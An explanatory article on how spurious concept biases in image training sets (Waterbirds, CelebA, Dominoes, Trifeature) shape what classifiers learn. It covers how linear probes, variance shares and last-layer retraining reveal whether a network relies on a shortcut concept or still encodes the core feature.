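# Spurious concept biases in training images: their effect on learned representations, and what probes can show about reliance

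## What is a concept bias, and how is one planted on purpose?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "sea turtle", to a picture. It learns its rule for choosing labels from a collection of labelled pictures. Training adjusts the network's internal weights over many passes through the collection until its answers match the labels. Anything in the pictures that helps predict the label can become part of the rule, even if it is unrelated to what the label means. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles are on a beach and only 15% are under water. A network trained on those photographs might learn to recognise turtles, beaches, or some blend of the two, and its score on similar photographs could be much the same in each case.

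A *concept* is a property of an image that people can name and label, such as a beach, stripes, or a ruler lying next to a mole. The *core feature* is the property that defines the label, such as the turtle in an image labeled "turtle". A *spurious correlation* is an association between a concept and the label that holds in the images at hand but is not part of what the label means. A collection of images has a *concept bias* when a concept appears with a label (or with another concept) more often than it would in a balanced collection, or when the concept is missing altogether. A *shortcut* is a spuriously correlated concept that the trained network relies on, so the term describes the network's behavior as well as the images.

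Naturally occurring biases are hard to study. Photos of turtles on beaches probably also differ from photos of turtles under water in lighting, pose and sharpness, and nobody has labelled all these differences. If a network fails on an underwater turtle, any of them could be the cause. Researchers therefore build image collections with a bias they planted themselves, then examine what the trained network has learned from it.

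### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset of this kind that has become a standard test case. They started from CUB, a set of bird photographs labelled by species, with a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards, as "waterbird", and every other species as "landbird". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background from the scene dataset Places, using ocean or lake scenes for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest scenes for land. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spuriously correlated concept.

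*ExMap* (2024), a paper on removing such shortcuts, lists how many images fall into each combination of label and concept:

| | Training, land background | Training, water background | Test, land background | Test, water background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 2,255 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 642 | 642 |

The bird and background are mismatched in only 240 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of the training set. It would score 50% on the test images, where Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds.

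The usual measure of bias strength is how often the concept and the label agree. Code the label y as +1 or −1 and the concept a as +1 or −1, and let the two agree with probability p. If both are balanced, each has mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is simply the average of the product ya. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, which gives

correlation = p · (+1) + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1.

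Agreement of 95% therefore means a correlation of 0.9, and agreement of 50% means no correlation. At 100%, the concept and the core feature predict the label equally well on every training image, so the labels favour neither. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for its simulated data, which has 90% agreement in training and 50% in testing. The formula is slightly off for Waterbirds because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. The correlation calculated from the table is about 0.87.

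### Selecting, pasting and rendering

One way to plant a bias is to choose which photographs go into the training set, without altering any of them. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) selected images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, so that the person's sex predicted the label "blond hair" in 98% of the training samples. They also selected slides from Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, so that the hospital predicted whether the slide showed a tumour in 100% of the training samples. For a third task, telling fireboats from lifeboats, they ran an automatic detector for water jets over the ImageNet photographs and filtered the training set by its output.

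Selection uses real images and sets how often the concept appears with the label, but it doesn't control other attributes that correlate with the concept. Bender and colleagues point out that in CelebA the label "blond hair" correlates with "female", but also with "heavy makeup" and "attractive". A researcher who selects on sex therefore probably plants those correlations too. Selection is also limited to images that already exist. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, by the count in *ExMap*, so any claim about blond men has to rest on those images.

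Pasting, or more generally altering existing images, gets around both difficulties. The experimenter can put any bird on any background, in any proportion, and make as many images of the rare combinations as needed. The alteration can also be a colour change rather than a distinct object, as in Colored-MNIST, which tints grey handwritten digits red or green. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) work with both planted and naturally occurring artifacts in medical data. They separate well-localised objects, such as rulers and band-aids, from artifacts with no location, such as a slight colour shift caused by a different scanner. They also warn that an artifact can overlap the part of the image that matters for the task. A band-aid over part of a lesion, for example, adds an artifact and also hides some of the lesion.

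Pasting mostly fails to control for traces of editing and flaws in the source data. A cut-out gull keeps the light of its original photograph, and its outline may show against the new sky, so the network could in principle detect signs of editing that no real photograph contains. Mistakes in the original labels also carry over. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on "Corrected Waterbirds", a version of the dataset with repaired labels. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a few wrong labels would have a large effect.

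Researchers have the most control when they draw the images from scratch. In Square, a synthetic dataset that Bender and colleagues use, the label depends on how bright a square is, and the brightness of the background is the planted concept. Each property is a number in a program, so a researcher can render the same scene twice with one number changed. The Elements dataset, made of simple rendered shapes, works the same way. However, synthetic images are less realistic, and tests that use them are sometimes circular. For their synthetic datasets, Bender and colleagues use an encoder that they trained on the numbers that generated the images, so each concept is linearly encoded "by construction". This is a sensible way to check a tool, but researchers can learn little from it about how a network trained on photographs would encode the same concepts.

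Whatever the method, researchers choose how strong the planted bias is, usually for a purpose. In Colored-MNIST, the colour matches the label 99% of the time, and *ExMap* explains that the researchers wanted ordinary training to do badly on the mismatched images. Accuracy was 39.6% in the worst cell, against 99.3% on average. Planted biases can show how a network responds to a bias of known strength, but not how often real image collections contain one that strong.

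### Probes and concept directions

A network processes an image in layers. The activations of a layer's units form a list of numbers, the vector z, which is that layer's *representation* of the image. Later layers transform it into further representations, and a final linear layer, the *readout*, computes the class scores (logits) from the last one.

A *linear probe* tests whether a concept can be recovered from z. The researcher freezes the network, collects representations of images with and without the concept, and fits a linear classifier to them:

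s(z) = w · z + b,

where w is a vector of weights, one for each unit in the layer, and b is a constant. If s(z) is positive the probe answers "water background", otherwise "land background". Only w and b change during fitting, and the network stays as it was. The probe's accuracy on fresh images is the share that it gets right, so it measures how well a single flat boundary through the layer's space separates images with the concept from images without it, for that particular collection of images. The baseline matters too. On a balanced collection guessing scores 50%, while on the Waterbirds training set a probe that always answered "land" would already score 74%.

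The vector w also gives a direction in the layer's space. Researchers take such a *concept direction* to stand for the concept, and call it a concept activation vector, or CAV, when they estimate it from examples with and without the concept. Projecting an image's representation onto the direction gives a concept score, which Pahde and colleagues use to rank images by how likely they are to contain an artifact. They also caution that the w which best separates two groups of images can be an inaccurate estimate of the direction along which the concept itself varies. (Usage differs here. Holstege and colleagues, and Bender and colleagues, also say "linear probe" for a linear classifier that predicts the label itself from frozen representations, which is closer to a new readout.)

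A concept is *decodable* from a representation when a probe, which is a new classifier trained on that representation, can predict it better than chance. The network *relies* on the concept if its output changes when the concept changes and all else stays the same. A concept can be decodable without the network relying on it, because the network's remaining layers may not use the information that the probe extracts. Suppose a network's last layer before the readout produced only two numbers per image, one tracking the bird and one tracking the background. A readout with weights (1, 0) would ignore the background, even though a probe with weights (0, 1) would recover it without error. A network can also rely on a concept that a linear probe fails to decode, because its later layers can combine activations nonlinearly.

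Holstege and colleagues give a real case in which the representation alone does not determine how much a classifier relies on the background. They took a network's final representations of Waterbirds images and fitted a linear classifier for bird type, once on the raw representations and once after whitening, a rescaling that gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations between them. Whitening raised accuracy in the worst of the four cells by 13.5 percentage points. The second classifier relied less on the background, although the network and images were the same. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, lists as an open problem that probes detect correlations in the activations rather than causal variables.

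### Checking reliance from behaviour

Since reliance is a claim about outputs, the direct check is to change the concept and watch the output. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) turned this into a measure, which *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) writes as

CaCE = E[f(x | do(c = 1))] − E[f(x | do(c = 0))].

Here f(x) is the classifier's output, E is the average over images, and "do" means that someone sets the concept to present or absent instead of selecting images where it already is. The 2019 paper's example is a classifier applied to pictures of doctors. The ideal test would replace each male doctor with a female one in the same clothes and position. This is often hard to do with photographs, so the paper uses generative models to approximate the swap.

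Changing the background in Waterbirds takes no generative model, because anyone with the bird outlines can paste the same gull onto a forest. For ordinary photographs, Bender and colleagues edit the image with a diffusion model. They count an edit only if it changes the real classifier's decision and a second pass through the encoder confirms that the intended concept changed. Using this method on ImageNet, they found that a classifier separating freight cars from passenger cars responds to a view down a receding railway track, a shortcut that nobody had planted. They concede that their editor may also change other parts of the picture, so an edit isolates the concept only approximately.

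Removing the concept is easier than swapping it, but the results are harder to interpret. *ExMap* reports that deleting the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images cut accuracy after standard training from 98.1% to 44.2%. Answering "landbird" every time would be right on more than three quarters of the images, so the network must have misclassified at least two in five landbirds as waterbirds. Some of the drop is surely due to reliance on the background. But an image with no background is also unlike anything in the training set, and the network seems to have treated the blank area more like water than like a missing background.

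The other behavioural check breaks the correlation at test time and scores each cell of the table separately. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds in the standard way. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average, with each cell weighted by its share of the biased training set, and 60.0% in its worst cell. Any bird could have been placed on either background, so comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water comes close to a true swap. The comparison is less exact in CelebA, where blond men and blond women differ in much besides sex.

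These scores also show that the strength of a bias predicts little by itself. Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA unaltered, and the correlation between blond hair and sex in it is only about 0.31 in size, calculated from the published counts. Yet accuracy in the worst cell was 41.1%, lower than on Waterbirds, where the correlation is 0.87. Training settings matter as well. On the same Waterbirds images, a much stronger penalty on large weights cut worst-cell accuracy to 21.3%, and stopping after a single pass through the data left it at 6.7%. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three large pretrained vision models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the Waterbirds correlation at all. The researchers had no explanation and dropped the dataset from their evaluation. Since planting a bias does not guarantee a shortcut, anyone who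 wants to study one has to check first that the network learned it.

### Three sets of images

An experiment of this kind uses images for three purposes. The *training set* trains the network, the *probe set* trains the probe, and the researcher runs the *audit set* through the trained network to examine it. A correlation can be present in any of these sets, whether or not it is present in the others.

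If the correlation is in the training set, the network may learn the concept as a shortcut and fail where the correlation breaks. If it is in the probe set, the probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, so its high accuracy and neat direction may reflect the wrong property. If it is in the audit set, a network that relies on the concept looks the same as one that ignores it, because the core feature and the concept lead to the same answers.

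A probe for "water background" fitted on the Waterbirds training images could reach 95% accuracy by detecting waterbirds, and held-out images with the same bias would not reveal this. Using equal numbers of images with and without the concept is not enough to prevent the problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used equal numbers and still found that accurate concept probes often depend heavily on features that predict the concept but are not necessary to it. The concept has to be balanced against everything that might stand in for it, and nobody has the full list for natural photographs.

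Choi and Lim point out that methods that look for bias in a network's mistakes cannot reveal its reliance on the ocean if the audit set has no images of birds away from the ocean. Experiments on skin lesions and on ToyBrains, a set of synthetic brain images, raise the same problem for methods that examine internal activations. Removing the 2,897 mismatched images from the Waterbirds test set raises the accuracy of the classifier that uses only the background from 50% to 100%.

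## What does training do with a concept that correlates with the label?

How strongly a concept correlates with the label is only part of what decides whether a network picks it up. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of networks trained on artificial features, separates two properties. The *predictivity* of a feature is the probability that it agrees with the label,

α = P(y = sign(f(x))),

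where f(x) is the feature's value for the input x. A positive value counts as a vote for one label and a negative value as a vote for the other. The background in the Waterbirds training set has a predictivity of 0.95. The *availability* of a feature is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it, and researchers have no agreed measure of this. Some hold that the easy features are low-frequency patterns, some that they are the ones a network with few parameters can learn, and others that they are the ones a linear probe can decode before any training. Planting a bias sets only the concept's predictivity. A weak bias in an easy concept could therefore do more harm than a strong bias in a hard one.

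### What survives training on one feature

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made their own images so they could control every correlation. Their Trifeature dataset has ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They rendered each of the 1,000 combinations 100 times, varying the position and rotation. Their Navon dataset shows a large letter (the "shape") built out of small copies of another letter (the "texture").

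They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one of these features while the others varied independently. Then they froze each network and fitted a linear probe for every feature, including those irrelevant to its task. The features were uncorrelated in the probe set. They also fitted probes to the same networks before training, when the weights were random.

Untrained networks set a high baseline for probes. On Trifeature, a probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer decoded colour perfectly before training. It decoded shape less accurately and texture less accurately still, though both were well above chance. On Navon, probes on the same untrained layer identified more than 60% of the letters correctly, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Random weights evidently preserve much of the information in an image, so when a probe decodes a concept from a trained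 network, training may not be the reason.

After training, the feature that the network had learned to name was more decodable than before, unless it was already at the ceiling. Features that the network didn't need became less decodable but stayed above chance. Hermann and Lampinen call these two effects enhancement and suppression. For example, training on shape removes some of the information about colour but leaves much of it in place.

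### Two features that predict the same label

Hermann and Lampinen then correlated pairs of features. At a matching probability of 0.5, for instance, half of the triangles are red and the rest are other colours. At 1.0, every triangle is red, so shape and colour predict the label equally well.

In that fully redundant case, the networks represented one feature more strongly than the other. When shape and colour both matched the label on every training image, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was less decodable than in the untrained network. When shape and texture were the redundant pair, shape dominated, and texture was less decodable in one layer than it had been before training. In each pair, the dominant feature was the one that had been easier to decode in the untrained network.

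Partial correlations had surprisingly little effect. One feature defined the label, and a second matched it with a probability between 0.1 (no correlation, given ten possible values) and 0.9. The second feature was suppressed about as much at moderate correlations as at none, and it rose slightly above its untrained level only at 0.9.

Both experiments include a feature that predicts the label perfectly. To see what happens when none does, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples from a simpler dataset without images. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 digits. The hard feature, in the other 16, was an XOR (whether two digits differ), which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, while the easy one ranged from 0.5 to 1. The researchers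 measured the network's reliance on each feature by testing it on inputs where the other feature carried no information about the label.

When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on the hard one. When the easy feature predicted the label correctly on 80% of inputs, the network relied mainly on it, even though the hard feature was correct on 90%. The two features err independently, so the hard one is right and the easy one wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of inputs, and the reverse holds on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The most accurate rule is therefore to ignore the easy feature and always follow the hard one.

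The hard feature was also missing from the representation. Probes could decode it reliably only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes trained on 2,048 examples did little better. However, a probe could recover a single digit with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the input that was unrelated to the label. So the network kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature without computing the feature itself.

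### Why the easy feature gets ahead

Networks probably rely on easy features partly because they learn them sooner. In runs where the easy feature had a predictivity of only 0.65, Hermann and Lampinen could decode it with about 75% accuracy before training, while the hard feature was at chance. The network learned the easy feature first and relied on it less as it learned the hard one, but the reliance never fell to zero.

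*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for this head start in a simplified mathematical model of training. The network learns the spurious feature faster at the beginning if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features in the input, and α is the share of training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The factor 2α − 1 is the correlation from the formula for bias strength, so at 95% agreement the background would need to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird to get ahead. At 60% agreement it would need to be five times as strong. Real networks don't have a single number for the strength of a background, so the condition is more useful for seeing how the two properties trade off than for predicting any particular case.

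*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a different account, based on the amount of data. It treats learning as describing the training labels in as few bits as possible, counting both the bits needed to write down the rule and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A simple shortcut takes fewer bits to write down than a complex rule, but more to correct. The bits needed for corrections grow with the number of examples, while the bits needed for the rule do not, so with enough data the complex rule takes fewer bits overall.

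Hermann and Lampinen's 256 examples can illustrate this. An easy rule that is right 80% of the time leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty per label, and a harder rule that is right 90% of the time leaves about 0.47. The harder rule therefore saves 0.25 bits per example, or roughly 65 bits over all 256. If describing the harder rule takes over 65 bits more than describing the easy one, the easy rule gives the shorter total description. With 10,000 examples the saving would be about 2,500 bits. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. If that holds more widely, some of the preference for easy features in small experiments comes from the small amount of data. More data would not help with a shortcut that matches every training label, though, because a more complex rule could not predict the labels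 any better.

A bias too weak to hurt accuracy may still affect the learned representation. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained small convolutional networks to name white shapes on a black background. They correlated shape with position, placing squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. When position matched the label in about 60% of the training images, the network did slightly better on a test set without the correlation than a network trained without the bias. But in the layer before the readout, images with shapes in similar positions had somewhat similar representations, a pattern that was absent in the network trained without the bias.

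This evidence is weak, since it consists of thin bands in a plot of pairwise similarities. It also seems to conflict with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that moderate correlations barely change decodability. But the two methods measure different things, because the similarity between two representations depends on how far apart the concept moves them, while a probe's accuracy does not.

### Equally well learned, unequally represented

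That distance can differ greatly between features a network has learned equally well. Researchers usually describe it with *principal components*. The representations of many images can be treated as a cloud of points in the layer's space, centred on zero. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, as measured by variance. The second is the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first few components to plot or simplify a representation.

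Suppose a layer has two units. The first encodes an easy feature as +3 or −3, and the second encodes a hard feature as +1 or −1. All four combinations are equally common, and there is no noise. The variance is 3² = 9 for the first unit and 1² = 1 for the second, for a total of 10.

| | Encoded at | Variance | Share of variance | Probe accuracy, both axes | Probe accuracy, top component only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
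| Easy feature | ±3 | 9 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard feature | ±1 | 1 | 10% | 100% | 50% |

The first principal component is the first axis. Keeping only that component reduces the four points to two, at +3 and −3, and loses the hard feature completely.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, looked for this pattern in trained networks. To remove competition between features, they trained each network to report several independent features through separate outputs, so it had to learn all of them. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of a single input digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The trained network got both right on every test input.

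They measured a feature's share of the variance by predicting the representation from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (total variance).

In the two-unit example, predicting from the hard feature gets the second axis exactly right but leaves an error of 9 on the first, so R² = 1 − 9/10 = 10%. The imbalance was similar in the trained networks. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%. Along the top two principal components, the representations clustered only by the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

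The hard feature still mattered to the network despite its small share. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the representations predicted with and without a feature, and added or subtracted it to push inputs to the other side. This flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller push, just as in the two-unit example, where moving a point from +1 to −1 takes a step of 2 and moving it from +3 to −3 takes a step of 6.

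Learning order explains part of the gap. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance. Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature through different sets of intermediate steps, and the variance spreads over those steps. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted all the variance tied to its inputs, the gap disappeared.

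How often a feature occurs also affects its share of the representation's variance. Features present in 10% of the examples accounted for a smaller share than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the network learned both perfectly. This is partly because a yes/no feature that occurs with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. The rarer feature would therefore have only 36% as much variance even if the network moved the representation by the same distance for both.

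The advantage for easy features is common but not universal. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, shape and texture of an object. In convolutional networks without residual connections (links that let a signal skip layers), colour, the easiest feature, had the largest share of the variance. In ResNets, which have such links, shape had the largest share, although the networks had learned colour first and shape last. With three objects in the image and only two possible answers per question, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape. In the networks trained on digits, one common combination of training settings, the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout, slightly favoured the hard feature. The variance share of a real concept, such as a hospital's scanner, is therefore hard to predict from the concept's difficulty alone.

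These shares affect any classifier later trained on the representation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers to a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well, and the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature when both were strong predictors. The two-unit example suggests why. To output ±1 from each feature, a classifier needs a weight of 1/3 for the easy feature and 1 for the hard one, and both gradual training and penalties on large weights favour the smaller weight. Whitening would scale both features to ±1 and remove this advantage, which fits the gain that Holstege and colleagues obtained on Waterbirds.

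Comparisons between networks have the same bias. Hermann and Lampinen found that a network trained on both features had a representation very similar to that of a network trained on the easy one alone. *Representation biases* adds that the first network's representation was very different from that of a network trained on the hard feature alone. Someone who compared the three would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first network had not learned the hard feature.

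### Does a network that takes the shortcut still learn the core feature?

Hermann and Lampinen found evidence that a strong shortcut can keep the core feature out of the representation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this seldom happens in practice. They built versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and another with birds on plain grey. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on each version and tested it on normal images and on birds against grey.

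| Training images | Worst-cell accuracy, normal test images | Worst-cell accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without mismatched images did badly when the background was misleading, but it recognised birds almost as well as the other networks when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits were roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. If the bird contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and a forest contributes −3, the network predicts "landbird", even though it has identified the bird correctly.

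*ExMap* reports a sharp drop with deleted backgrounds, in contrast to the result with grey ones, apparently because the network there treated the blank area as water. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in another of their datasets, where a blank area looks more like the digit 1 than the digit 0, so they also tested the representation directly.

The test retrains only the last layer. It discards the readout, keeps the rest of the network frozen, and fits a new readout on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from each cell. The new readout is a linear probe for the core feature, fitted on a probe set without the correlation. Retraining raised accuracy in the worst cell from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by the biased training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when the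 network stops using a background that usually predicts the label.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then asked whether training methods designed to resist shortcuts produce better representations. Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst cell instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds it reached 90.6% in the worst cell, against 68.8% for standard training. Retraining the last layer of both networks brought the scores to 90% for Group DRO and 91.1% for standard training. Across six image and text datasets, no method of this kind beat standard training by more than 1 or 2 percentage points after this retraining, so the methods had mostly improved the last layer.

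#### How much of this is pretraining?

Izmailov and colleagues also ran a control that considerably weakens the Waterbirds result. They took the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, without training it on Waterbirds, and fitted only a new readout on the balanced images. It scored 88.2% in the worst cell, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. A larger network, ConvNext Large, scored 94% without Waterbirds training and 94.3% with it. Its pretraining data, ImageNet-22k, is larger than ImageNet and has many of the same bird types as classes. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds.

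So the Waterbirds experiments mostly show that training on biased images doesn't destroy a core feature the network already had. They provide much less evidence about whether a network without that feature would learn it from biased images. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

The better evidence comes from networks without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on the Dominoes datasets, in which each image has two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart and serve as the shortcut. The bottom half shows the core feature, which is either a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a photograph of a car or a truck. The top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

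At 95% and 99%, a retrained last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. At 100%, the original networks scored 0% in the worst cell, meaning they followed the top half every time. Retraining still gave high accuracy for the 7s and 9s and for the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. So in most of these cases the networks had learned the core feature even though the labels didn't require it. The cars and trucks combined a perfect shortcut with a large gap in difficulty, close to the conditions under which Hermann and Lampinen found that the core feature disappeared.

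*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) supports the pessimistic view with a theoretical analysis of a two-layer convolutional network. It tracks how closely each unit's weights align with the spurious and core features. The network quickly learns the spurious feature, while its alignment with the core feature barely changes from its initial value. Kirichenko and colleagues' measurements suggest that this result is too pessimistic for deeper networks on many image tasks, at least when a few training images break the correlation.

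The hardest case is still in dispute. In 2020, Shah and colleagues paired the digits with cars and trucks in the same way, and found that replacing the vehicle half of the image left the networks' predictions unchanged. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this experiment, ranks the components of what the networks learned, and reports that the top-ranked ones do respond to the vehicles. Both findings could be correct, because a network can encode the vehicles and still base its answer on the digit.

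#### What happens to the shortcut concept itself

Training on biased images does not always make the spurious concept easier to decode. Izmailov and colleagues fitted balanced probes for the concept before and after training. They found no consistent change on Waterbirds or on a set of satellite images. On CelebA, where the person's sex is the shortcut, sex became *less* decodable in many networks after training. The networks started with pretrained features, so the background in Waterbirds was already easy to decode, and training only had to give it more weight in the prediction. An auditor who looks for shortcuts by checking which concepts became more decodable could miss both the background and sex.

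#### The limits of retraining the last layer

Retraining only the last layer can use only the information that earlier layers make linearly available. When Kirichenko and colleagues showed an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 images with conflicting shape and texture, it classified them by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gives 81.4%. The original last layer evidently left some available shape information unused, but most of the improvement required changes to earlier layers.

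*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) identifies a more specific obstacle, global average pooling. Many convolutional networks end with this step, which reduces each unit's map of responses across the image to a single average. Suppose a unit responds to feathers in the centre and to waves at the edges. The two responses are in different places on the map, but the average mixes them, and no new readout can separate them within that unit. The paper replaces the average with a trainable weighting of image locations, so the network can select the bird's part of the map before pooling. This supports the claim that the core feature is present, but it also shows that the final representation can understate how well the network has separated that feature from the spurious one.

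The 2026 observation about DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP also turns out to concern a readout. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* did not train these networks on Waterbirds. Its researchers took frozen representations and fitted one linear classifier for bird type on the biased training set and another on a balanced set. They wanted to know how much of the gap between the two they could close by removing components tied to the background:

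score = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (balanced accuracy − biased accuracy).

If the biased classifier is already nearly as good as the balanced one, the denominator is close to zero and the score is mostly noise. The paper doesn't report the accuracies. Only the classifier, not the networks themselves, was trained on images with the correlation. The remark therefore doesn't show that these three networks would resist the shortcut if they were fully trained on Waterbirds.

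It does fit the idea that a classifier uses whichever feature is most available. If pretraining has already made bird type easy to read, a linear classifier gains little by using the background, even when the background matches the bird type 95% of the time. Results for other networks vary widely. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds in the standard way. ConvNext Large reached 88.9% accuracy in the worst cell, but many others were near 20%.

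## What happens to concepts that training never showed or never separated?

The Waterbirds training set contains a few mismatched images, so a rule based only on the background sometimes fails during training. Other biases have no such exceptions. A collection of skin-lesion photographs might contain no rulers. It might show rulers next to benign lesions but never next to malignant ones, so that a missing ruler predicts cancer. Or rulers and band-aids might appear only together. These three kinds of absence affect the trained network differently.

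### Concepts that appear in no training image

Many concepts can be decoded even from untrained networks, so a trained network probably carries some information about things absent from its training data. It is less clear whether this information affects the output. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with drawings of robots.

Their benchmark is for *concept bottleneck models*, which classify an image in two steps. A set of detectors g₁ to gₘ first estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present, and a second model h then predicts the label from those answers alone:

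prediction = h(g₁(x), …, gₘ(x)).

A person can inspect the intermediate answers and correct any that are wrong, but only for concepts on the list, which may omit one that matters.

The task is to distinguish two fictional kinds of robot, Glorps and Drents. Several body parts count towards "Glorp", and pointy feet count most. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The training images contain only six, three of each type, while the test images contain all ten equally often. In one experiment, the concept list has an entry for each of the six familiar foot shapes but none for "pointy", so the correct answer to every foot question is "no" for a robot with a new foot shape. Even after Skirzyński and colleagues corrected every answer, the standard model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of those with familiar feet. When a single entry recorded whether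 the feet were pointy or flat, the figures were 91% and 93%.

A variant, the concept embedding model (CEM), could in principle do better because it replaces each yes/no answer with a learned vector of 16 numbers, which can carry extra information from the image. Skirzyński and colleagues fitted two linear probes for pointy versus flat feet to the six vectors for feet. They fitted one on the training robots and the other on robots with new foot shapes, and tested both on robots with new foot shapes. They also measured the *logit gap*, which is how much higher the CEM's average logit for "Glorp" was for pointy feet than for flat ones.

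| Training run | Probe fitted on new feet | Probe fitted on training robots | Logit gap, familiar feet | Logit gap, new feet | CEM accuracy, familiar feet | CEM accuracy, new feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 89.9% | 11.3 | 7.7 | 90.4% | 83.1% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 57.6% | 7.6 | 1.6 | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 29.6% | 8.4 | 0.1 | 89.9% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 47.5% | 13.3 | 0.9 | 91.1% | 71.2% |

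The vectors contain information about the new foot shapes, but it lies along a different direction. Suppose a representation has two numbers, with familiar pointy and flat feet at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and new ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe fitted on familiar feet would have weights (1, 0) and give every new foot a score of 0, although a probe with weights (0, 1) would separate the new feet perfectly. The part of the CEM that predicts the label also learned only from familiar feet, so it has the same problem. In run 3, a probe fitted on familiar feet did much worse than guessing on new ones, so its direction must have pointed partly the wrong way for them.

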